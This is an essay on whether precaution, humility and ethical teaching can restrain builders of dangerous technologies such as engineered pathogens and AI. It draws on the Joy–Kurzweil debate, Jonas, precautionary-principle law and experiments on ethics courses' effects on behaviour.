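# Whether precaution and ethical teaching can restrain technologies that irresponsible actors are willing to build

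## The question and the argument in outline

Some technologies could do great harm even if only one person, company or state built them. Two ways of preventing this recur in the literature: persuading everyone who could build such a technology to hold back, and using law or force to stop those who will not. People still debate how far persuasion can succeed without force for nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, human embryo editing, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space) and artificial intelligence. Much of the debate still follows arguments that a few technologists made in 2000 and 2001.

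The debate began with Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired* (2000). Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had helped to create the Java programming language, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics because their products might one day copy themselves, whereas a bomb can be used only once. He also worried about who could use them. Building a nuclear weapon had required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. In the newer fields, he thought, knowledge alone would be enough, and small groups or individuals could have it. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

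Joy considered defensive shields and rejected them, partly because they would come too late and partly because he expected their side effects to be as dangerous as the threat. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not think goodwill would be enough, so inspectors would have to check compliance. The inspections would resemble those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, extending to company laboratories and computer networks, and he predicted strong resistance to the loss of privacy. As part of this enforcement, scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice. The whole scheme depended on a condition that Joy stated openly, "if we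 could agree, as a species", and his critics targeted that condition.

### The replies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had set off Joy's alarm, accepted that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) attributed the disagreement to "granularity", meaning how large a piece of technology one gives up. Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to give up all of it, which Kurzweil thought neither desirable nor feasible. He argued that giving up one whole field would fail as well. Nanotechnology, for example, involved many separate projects with different aims, and abandoning it would push the research underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on the expertise. It would also mean telling people with cancer that their treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same techniques.

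Kurzweil was willing to relinquish only a narrow set of technologies. The Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, proposed that nanotechnologists should not develop devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil endorsed this and a ban on devices that carry their own copying instructions. A permitted device would have to request them from a secure central server, which could block the request. He supplemented these professional rules with regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, so his proposal was not purely voluntary either.

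The philosopher Max More was harsher. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would not agree to forgo technologies that promised wealth, medicine and military advantage. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He welcomed Kurzweil's narrow restrictions as far as they went, but thought that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even those. Partial relinquishment would then disarm responsible people and leave the powerful tools to hateful and authoritarian ones. It would also prolong the suffering of billions of people from illness and ageing that the technologies might relieve, which More could not reconcile with any plausible moral view. He wanted open societies to develop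 the technologies faster and work on protections as they went.

A third reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who thought that Joy had left society out of his account. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recalled forecasts from the 1950s that every house would have its own nuclear power plant. Those forecasts left out the protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties that slowed the spread of nuclear power almost to a halt. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) observed that the individual refusal of conscientious scientists looked weak beside the threat that Joy described, and they looked for stronger restraints. They found some in the case of genetically modified crops. The industry had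 seemed unstoppable, but within a short time European groups put legal and regulatory obstacles in its way, consumers rejected its products and Monsanto had to suspend its research on sterile seeds. They argued that laboratories also restrain one another, since rivals and collaborators constantly watch each other's work. They granted that accidents and deliberate misuse would remain a threat, though probably not one to humanity's existence, and warned that exaggerating the danger could make civil liberties seem like a luxury.

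Much of the dispute was about who would obey the rules. Joy's proposal needed almost universal agreement, with inspectors to catch the exceptions. Kurzweil trusted responsible technologists to keep a few narrow rules and left the rest to regulators and police. According to More, the people who mattered most would probably ignore narrow and broad rules alike. Brown and Duguid argued that obedience did not have to begin with conscience, because on their account pressure from angry customers and farmers was enough to change what Monsanto's managers did. Such pressure works less well on a hermit than on a company that sells things. Brown and Duguid conceded in a note that people who cut themselves off from social networks, as Kaczynski did, can pose a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole".

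Much the same dispute has since arisen over AI. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Kurzweil declined to sign it, partly because those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not (*My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, 2023). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the leading laboratories must slow the pace at which they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Doubts about compliance followed within days. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.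 In China, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributed the appeal to a wish to keep market dominance, and a Chinese developer who accepts that explanation has little reason to join in.

### Terms

The writers above use a few words loosely, so they are defined here. *Precaution* means holding back from an action that might cause serious harm, even though no one has proved that it would. Its best-known formal version is the precautionary principle of environmental law. *Humility* means recognizing that one's knowledge and foresight about a technology are limited, and acting accordingly. Joy came to it through decades of trying to make software reliable, which led him to believe that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things.

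*Ethical teaching* means any attempt to change conduct by persuasion, including university courses, professional codes, sermons, public appeals and oaths. The term covers Joy's Hippocratic oath and the 2023 open letter but excludes laws, even those whose drafters hope they will also educate.

A *capable actor* is a person, group, company or state that could build the technology if it chose to, whatever its motives. *Relinquishment* is a deliberate decision not to develop a technology at all, so pausing or slowing development does not count. Kurzweil's narrow rules exclude the self-copying device but allow other nanotechnology, so they count as relinquishment only if "the technology" means that device.

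### Four kinds of builder

Capable actors might build a dangerous thing for quite different reasons, and what restrains one of them may do nothing to another.

Some irresponsible actors want to cause harm. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy, who had feared being a target himself, remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician and not as a molecular biologist. Public discussion is usually about malicious actors, perhaps because their motive is easy to understand.

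Reckless builders see a serious risk to other people and go ahead without giving it due weight, though they do not want the harm. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb, as Joy describes them, may be an example. Fear that Hitler might get the weapon had driven the project, and that reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some of the physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop, but it continued, in Joy's view mostly through momentum. The team went on to the first test, Trinity, although an early calculation by the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation, as Joy tells it, cut the chance of destroying the world to three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is still some 7,000 expected deaths from one hazard of one test. The example is arguable, because the physicists did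 check, and Teller said that he was later able to rule out ignition altogether. Someone who thinks that three in a million was an acceptable risk in wartime will not call them reckless.

A competitor under pressure may see the risk clearly, weigh it properly and wish that everyone would stop, yet it builds because rivals will gain if it alone holds back. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and wrote that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole field, which no single company could do by restraining itself.

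The last kind of irresponsible actor means well but makes the wrong judgement. In October 2005 scientists published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. The two had been opponents in 2000, but they now agreed on a narrow restraint, which was to publish the specific scientific findings and share the complete sequence only with scientists who could give suitable security assurances. A committee of biosecurity experts had reviewed the work before publication, and according to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*, all the reviewers thought the benefits of publishing far exceeded the risks. The case is an example of conscientious people making a mistake only if Kurzweil and Joy were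 right, and nobody involved could have settled that by examining their own motives.

From here on, an *irresponsible actor* is a capable actor who would build despite a serious risk to others, whether out of malice, recklessness or competitive pressure. The term describes what the actor would do, so it can apply even to a decent person under competitive pressure. A *mistaken actor* is a capable actor who means well but wrongly judges that building is beneficial.

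### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument that runs through the exchange can be put in seven steps.

1. For some technologies, one builder is enough to cause the harm.
2. Precaution and ethical teaching restrain only those who accept them.
3. Some capable actors will not accept them.
4. Diffusion increases the number of capable actors.
5. So precaution and ethical teaching alone do not prevent the harm.
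6. Society can stop the unwilling at an acceptable price.
7. So society should stop them.

Step 1 concerns *single-builder harm*, which occurs in full if even one capable actor goes ahead. An escaped self-copying organism would be an example, unlike ordinary air pollution, to which each polluter adds a little. The word "only" in step 2 makes acceptance necessary for restraint but not sufficient, since an actor can sincerely believe in precaution and still build after wrongly judging that the case does not call for it. *Diffusion*, in step 4, is the spread of a capability to more actors as tools get cheaper and knowledge becomes easier to obtain. Joy's fear of small groups depends on diffusion, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future discovery could make civilisation's devastation likely unless governments gain far stronger powers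 of prevention.

Steps 1 to 5 form the *insufficiency argument*. Its conclusion is modest, because "alone" allows that precaution and teaching may do a great deal of good, for instance by reducing the number of people who have to be stopped. The *enforcement argument* adds steps 6 and 7, where "stop" means by law, by denial of materials or by force. The "price" in step 6 includes money, lost privacy and freedom, and the lost benefits of any other research that enforcers shut down along with the dangerous kind. Step 7 also assumes, though few of the participants said so, that society ought to prevent a grave harm when it can do so at an acceptable price and has no better means.

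One can accept the insufficiency argument and reject the enforcement argument. Someone might think that no inspectorate could find every small laboratory, that one able to do so would be worse than the danger, or that spending on vaccines and other defences would save more lives than spending on policing. More took roughly this position in 2000. He was sure that the least careful developers would ignore appeals to restraint, but he thought that adding coercion to Joy's plan would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

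## Precaution and humility as rules for those who accept them

Step 2 of the argument treats precaution as something an actor can accept or reject. Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who did much to turn precaution into a duty, wanted it to guide whole societies but doubted that free societies would accept it. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He never used the term "precautionary principle", but scholars generally credit him with its theoretical foundation, according to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014).

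### Jonas's imperative

Jonas (1972) had worked out his starting point in *Technology and Responsibility*, some years before the book. He wrote that older moral rules dealt with people who were alive at the same time and near one another. Anyone of goodwill could tell whether an act obeyed a rule such as "love thy neighbour", and nobody blamed a careful person for unintended remote effects. Nature seemed too large for people to damage. He illustrated this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which farmers plough the earth year after year without exhausting it.

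He argued that modern technology had ended all this. Its effects reach across the planet and into the distant future, many are irreversible, and they accumulate, so each generation faces conditions that past experience has not prepared it for. The power to act also grows faster than the ability to predict the consequences.

Jonas tested the old ethics on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which asks whether you could will, without contradicting yourself, that everyone act on your principle. Someone could pass that test and still ruin the future, because the idea of humanity coming to an end contains no contradiction. Jonas therefore proposed an imperative about consequences, which in its simplest wording reads "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He admitted that a person could break this rule too without contradiction, and that its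 ultimate grounding would have to be metaphysical. This matters for step 2 because, even on Jonas's account, logic alone will not persuade an actor who does not care whether humanity continues.

Jonas wrote that his imperative addressed public policy rather than private conduct, since one person's choices seldom have effects on the scale that concerned him. He was also thinking mainly of slow damage from production, consumption and population growth. This is *cumulative harm*, which grows roughly in proportion to how many actors go ahead. If half the world's polluters hold back, roughly half the damage does not happen. Partial restraint does not reduce single-builder harm in the same proportion, and much of the difficulty in applying Jonas's ethics to engineered organisms comes from that difference.

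Jonas's practical rule was to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". If one credible forecast is that a technology will end hunger and another is that it will end humanity, policy should follow the second. The rule rested on an axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole, so it does not apply to ordinary decisions such as whether a town should build a bypass. The word "essence" does, however, extend the rule to technologies that need not kill anyone, such as the behaviour-controlling drugs and genetic design of future people that worried Jonas.

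The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports an objection to this rule by the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm. They argued that anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted picture of the world, and may do more harm than good in the long run. One answer draws on the philosopher Stephen John's distinction between ordinary science, which looks for the truth, and the science that regulators use, which is mainly meant to avoid harm. A lower standard of proof for danger may suit regulators' science but not ordinary science. That seems right as far as it goes, provided that regulators remember which kind they are doing.

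### Would free societies hold back?

Fear restrains people well enough when the danger is close, and Jonas thought ordinary fear would mostly be enough to prevent nuclear war. Because distant dangers do not frighten people on their own, he wanted them to train themselves to imagine the future and fear for their descendants, though those who most need this training may refuse it. He called this use of imagined futures a "heuristics of fear".

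He was no more confident about parliaments, because elected governments answer to present interests and "the non-existent has no lobby". In the book he went much further, considering whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might become necessary. He thought a sobered form of Marxism might be better than capitalism at getting people to live frugally, and wondered whether politicians would have to resort to Plato's "noble lie". He also hoped that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few.

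The political theorist Kerry Whiteside reads Jonas's passages on tyranny as eco-authoritarianism. Dinneen replies that Jonas is using the heuristics of fear in them, describing a tyranny so that people will accept limits before anyone has a reason to impose one. This is a generous reading, and Dinneen himself asks whether a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny has ever existed. On either reading, Jonas did not count on voluntary restraint. He wanted restraint "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which puts him closer to the enforcement argument than his reputation as a moralist suggests.

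Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, doubted that anyone could compel restraint. He studied "technique", his term for all the methods that people adopt in any field because they are the most efficient, from machinery to advertising. In a 1983 essay excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018), he wrote that philosophers and theologians have no influence on technical specialists and cannot get them to abandon a line of research for the sake of some value. He then asked who was supposed to impose moral ends on technique, and answered, "No one knows." He argued that politicians do not understand technique, each specialist understands only a tiny part of it, and councils of the wise mostly demonstrate their own importance. He also thought that the people who would have to direct technique have grown up adapting to it, so they cannot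 judge it independently.

If Ellul is right, step 2 is too weak, since precaution would fail even among those who accept it. The American environmental movement is an awkward case for him, because it won clean air and water laws and a federal agency to enforce them. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, defend him by saying that he never denied such victories and only placed them within a larger tendency. But a thesis is hard to test when every success counts as a local exception. The European resistance to modified crops that Brown and Duguid described would presumably count as one too.

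Hanks and Hanks also cite Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms because guns undermined the samurai order. They succeeded while the country was isolated, but Japan went back to making guns in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers came to seem a threat. Hanks and Hanks take this as evidence of how hard it is to withdraw a technology once people have it. A more ordinary explanation is that Japan's restraint ended when it had to deal with armed outsiders who had never shared it. Jonas's account of technical progress is compatible with this explanation. As Theis (2019) summarises him, Jonas listed competition and the pursuit of power among the causes of progress and thought that each novelty spreads quickly through a worldwide technological community.

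### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Governments adopted the idea of precaution at about the time Jonas was writing. It began in German environmental policy as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of taking care beforehand", and spread into international declarations in versions with very different requirements.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The standard text is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only one bad argument for delay, so a government could honour Principle 15 and still permit nearly anything, as long as it did not give scientific doubt as its reason.

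The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an action until someone has shown that it is safe. The United Nations' *World Charter for Nature* (1982) comes close to this. Under the Charter, the proponents of an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and where nobody fully understands the possible harm, the activity "should not proceed". In 1998 a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, likewise put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

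In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form, which is that it gives no guidance because every available step, including doing nothing, carries some risk. In drug regulation, one of the fields he discusses, keeping a new drug off the market until it is proven safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease, so the strong form forbids both approving the drug and withholding it.

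Sunstein argues that many people find the principle useful because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than it deserves and notice the dangers that are easiest to recall. They also neglect how unlikely a disaster is and overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere in the system. Others use the principle strategically, such as the European farmers who, in his example, invoke it to keep out American competitors. These farmers do accept the principle, but they might abandon it if the market changed.

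Defenders of the strong precautionary principle answer that it imposes a burden of proof, not a ban. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, values it because it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. That is a benefit, but it does not settle what a regulator should do when the finished research is inconclusive.

### Two attempts at repair

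Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, accepted that precaution needs limits and looked for them in decision theory. Under the maximin rule, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule leads to silly choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Maximin favours the first because 6 is better than 5. But if the better circumstances are 99 per cent likely, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

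In 2006 Gardiner therefore confined the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats under consideration are realistic.

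Gardiner's rule prevents the paralysis Sunstein describes in many cases, since not every side effect of a regulation is unacceptable in Gardiner's sense. But its second condition makes the rule hard to apply to the technologies discussed here. Judging by his reply to Joy, Max More cares greatly about the gains, so he could fully accept the rule and conclude that it does not apply.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), relied instead on proportionality, meaning that the precaution should match the threat. He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the measures that remain. For example, one version of the principle might call for action against any credible threat of catastrophe. A carbon tax might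 slow economic growth, but if no one can make a credible case that the tax would be catastrophic, this version recommends the tax without forbidding it. A version that called for action against any harm would forbid both the emissions and the tax, so Steel would discard it. The consistency requirement directly addresses Sunstein's objection. It helps less when both sides can credibly predict catastrophe, as when one group fears that research will produce an engineered pathogen and another fears a natural pandemic that only the same research could stop.

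People committed to precaution can disagree about what it requires. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Treating it with iron acetate would harm the animals that drink there, a harm valued at 5, while the death of the lake is a harm valued at 12. Scientists in the example hold three opinions about what the treatment would do.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
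|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of treating it (−17). Minimax regret, a rival rule, compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice would have been. That gap is at most 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule favors treatment. Hansson thought maximin the properly precautionary rule, while others have defended minimax regret. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, denies that any single rule captures precaution and doubts that it makes sense to rank versions from weak to strong. Two conscientious regulators could therefore both accept precaution and give a laboratory opposite answers.

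### What humility recommends

Humility seems easier to ask for than precaution, since hardly anyone claims to foresee everything. Jonas wanted a new kind of humility, based on how far people's power to act exceeds their power to foresee and judge, rather than on how little they can do, as in the past. Ignorance of the final consequences then becomes a reason for restraint, which he called second best to wisdom.

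Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and society, tried to turn this attitude into a procedure. In "Technologies of Humility" (2003) she criticised governments' reliance on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which tend to make the future look more manageable than it is. Her "technologies" are institutional habits for dealing with what those methods leave out. She proposed four subjects for officials to examine together with the public. *Framing* is about how people have defined the problem and whether a different definition would lead to other solutions. *Vulnerability* is about who is likely to get hurt and why. *Distribution* is about who gains and who loses, and *learning* is about how a society learns from experience when different groups interpret the same events differently. She meant these inquiries to supplement expert prediction, not replace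 it.

Her questions slow a decision and broaden what it takes into account, but they do not determine the answer. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, similarly defends precaution as a way to steer innovation towards better options by gathering more information and comparing more alternatives, including doing nothing. This is more attractive than the caricature of precaution as a blanket veto. However, it depends on someone convening the discussion, and people who build a technology in secret will not take part.

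Max More began from the same ignorance and reached nearly the opposite advice. He drafted the proactionary principle in 2004 and revised it in 2005 into ten component principles, one of which was to treat technological and natural risks on the same basis. The writer Kevin Kelly reduced these to five in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*: anticipate, assess continuously, rank the risks (natural ones included), compensate quickly for harm, and redirect a bad technology instead of prohibiting it. Kelly argues that laboratory tests and forecasts seldom reveal the effects that matter most, so the only reliable test of a technology is to use it and keep watching. Early critics of the car worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but traffic jams, suburbs and accumulated exhaust fumes appeared only when cars were everywhere.

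Kelly has a point about cars. The harm built up over decades, so governments had time to require seat belts and cleaner exhausts. Jonas and Kelly agree that foresight is poor but disagree over whether a society can correct its mistakes. If one release of a self-copying organism could do all the damage, monitoring it in use would not help, and quick compensation would be possible only if people survived to pay and receive it. The proactionary principle may well be the better guide for most inventions but fail for the few that this argument is about.

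### A ban in one country

These are all rules for making decisions, and such a rule guides only those who use it. In *Precaution and Ethics*, a study for a Swiss government ethics committee, Munthe (2017) notes that ethical questions about biotechnology arise for individual farmers and scientists as well as for organised groups and public institutions. Any of them can adopt a precautionary rule, but doing so does not commit anyone else to it.

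Suppose three laboratories in one country are altering a bird flu virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals. Suppose also that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an escape that starts a pandemic, for a combined risk of about three in a thousand. The country's regulator applies the strong form of the precautionary principle and bans the experiment. Two teams turn to other work, but the third moves to a country without such a rule and continues.

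If the new laboratory is as careful as the old one, the ban has cut the yearly risk from three in a thousand to one in a thousand, a large benefit that the rest of the world shares. The ban has also delayed the third team somewhat, and the first country no longer supplies money or premises. But if poorer containment abroad makes the new laboratory three times as risky as the old one, the benefit is gone. If it is four times as risky, the ban has left everyone worse off, including the people it was supposed to protect, because a pandemic would cross the border.

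The third team might also publish its method. Each extra laboratory adds to the risk of escape, but publication is more like single-builder harm, because one team is enough to cause it. Once the method is public, a malicious reader in the first country can use it as easily as a reader anywhere else. Because two teams gave up, the regulator may have delayed this danger, but it has not prevented it. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it, for example whether they develop a vaccine in the meantime.

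Kelly generalises from cases of this sort. He writes that bans on technologies "only change their address", and points out that bans on genetically modified food moved the crops to other continents. For the critics of those crops this was not nothing. A European farmer who did not want modified pollen in the next field got what he asked for, because that harm is local. A ban protects people from relocated work roughly in proportion to how local the harm is, and an engineered virus is about as far from local as harm can be. (Whether a country that abstains thereby hands the field to worse people is a separate question.)

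Principle 14 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which comes directly before the principle on precaution, says that states should cooperate to discourage or prevent the transfer to other states of activities that cause severe environmental degradation or harm human health. The word "should" lets a state that wants to host a relocated laboratory ignore the principle. Even a state that supports precaution may decline to adopt it as a general rule. Sunstein quotes the American official John Graham, who said in 2002 that his government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle to be mythical, "like a unicorn".

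### When precaution becomes law

Much precaution is now law, so even a factory owner who regards it as superstition must obey the rules that follow from it. Under the European Union's treaty, environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle", and according to Stirling the principle later became a general principle of European law. Canada has put Rio's definition into its Environmental Protection Act, as a witness explained in parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca. In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

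In 2023 many American AI companies gave the Biden administration voluntary assurances of caution. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, these had "largely melted away" by early 2025, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a competitive model. Ethics Unwrapped treats the European Union's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle. A company cannot drop its duties under the Act just because a rival has released something impressive, although legislators can still change them. The Act also covers foreign developers who sell in the EU.

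So step 2 is false if "precaution" includes precautionary law, because such law restrains many people who reject the idea behind it. The objection still holds where the law does not reach, as with a foreign developer who sells nothing in Europe or a domestic one whom no inspector finds. States also tend to exempt some of their own activities, and the AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military use. Vague wording can narrow the law's reach further. Carter and Peterson find the European treaty's account of precaution unhelpfully vague as a decision rule, which leaves officials and courts to decide how much it forbids.

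The reply also changes the subject, because the insufficiency argument is about precaution and teaching "alone", and a law with inspectors and penalties adds force to precaution. Anyone who cites the AI Act against step 2 has therefore partly accepted the enforcement argument, and will need licensing or treaties to cover the builders the Act misses. But such laws exist because enough legislators and voters first came to accept precaution. Campaigners may therefore help to stop reckless builders by persuading legislators and voters, even if they cannot persuade the builders themselves.

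## What ethical teaching changes in people's conduct

Ethical teaching with no law behind it can restrain builders only if it changes their conduct. A course can more easily improve students' knowledge and stated judgement. Students may learn the rules for handling dangerous viruses and come to say that a certain experiment would be wrong, yet run it anyway when their careers depend on it. Researchers have mostly measured knowledge and judgement, since questionnaires are cheap and people seldom misbehave where they can be observed.

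### What students know and say

The evidence is most plentiful for scientists. In 2017 Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. They found sizeable benefits, which had grown over the previous decade. However, *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) points out that the review did not attempt to judge courses by behaviour, because almost all the studies had measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of standards. The review is therefore good evidence that scientists learn something from these courses, but much weaker evidence that they behave better afterwards.

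Results in business schools are poorer. *A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. Some training may even do slight harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports a failed attempt to discourage scientists from bending the rules of good research. If anything, the intervention seemed to encourage them to rationalise doing so. The same paper cites evidence that ethics training can leave researchers overconfident about handling ethical problems, which is especially risky in an actor who is already mistaken.

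Professional codes are another kind of ethical teaching, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Everyone imagined joining a company and said how they would act in 11 short dilemmas. About half, chosen at random, learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a brief version of it. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma.

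One dilemma resembled the scandal at Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to meet pollution limits only when they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

This does not prove that codes are useless. The control group had also received a mild ethical prompt, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general appeal, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. McNamara and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in other fields, several of which found that people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, while others found no effect. But the answers in this experiment were all about intentions, so if people flatter themselves in questionnaires, the share who would write the software on a real manager's orders may be higher.

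### What people do

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied food purchases because people buy food often and the purchases leave a record. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with an optional video. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

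Schwitzgebel was wrong, since the meat group went on to buy meat less often. The researchers obtained campus receipts for 495 of the students and looked at purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Stated opinions shifted too, with 43 per cent of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29 per cent of the charity group. But the correlation between a student's opinion and the same student's later purchases was weak, at −0.13 (where −1 would mean that disapproval perfectly predicted buying less meat), so something other than a change of belief may have caused part of the drop in meat purchases.

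The experiment had weaknesses. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but found no effect on what they bought. Only a third redeemed it, and about 10 per cent of those in each group bought a vegetarian or vegan item. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students and teaching assistants whose diets varied. Among the 113 students with receipts, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, while it held steady among 226 students who had not taken the courses. The effect is probably real, at least for this subject and these students.

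How long the effect lasts is less certain. In the first experiment it seemed to last at least several weeks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who followed 215 economics students at Occidental College, in California, for an academic year. After a talk of about 55 minutes on the climate and health effects of meat, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent. By the end of the year it had returned to roughly its original level.

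Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, found no clear evidence that even a career in ethics improves conduct. They compared ethics professors with other philosophers on 17 measures, including answering students' emails and returning library books. With every measure weighted equally, the ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time and the other philosophers 31.0 per cent, a difference easily explained by chance.

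Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, and found that the ethicists held somewhat stricter views. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the remaining professors. When asked about their last evening meal, 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten a mammal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the remaining professors.

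These professors chose to study ethics, so the comparison cannot show how studying it affected them. Another of the 17 measures, whether they left cups behind in a conference room, is also far less serious than releasing a pathogen. But Schwitzgebel and Rust examined at least one grave choice, whether to join the Nazi party in 1930s Germany, and ethicists did no better than other professors there either. Skill in stating ethical principles evidently does not guarantee that people follow them. He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies, had published ethical principles of his own.

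### Engineers and AI developers

There seems to be no comparable experiment on people who build software or AI systems. Recent studies of these developers rely mostly on self-reports.

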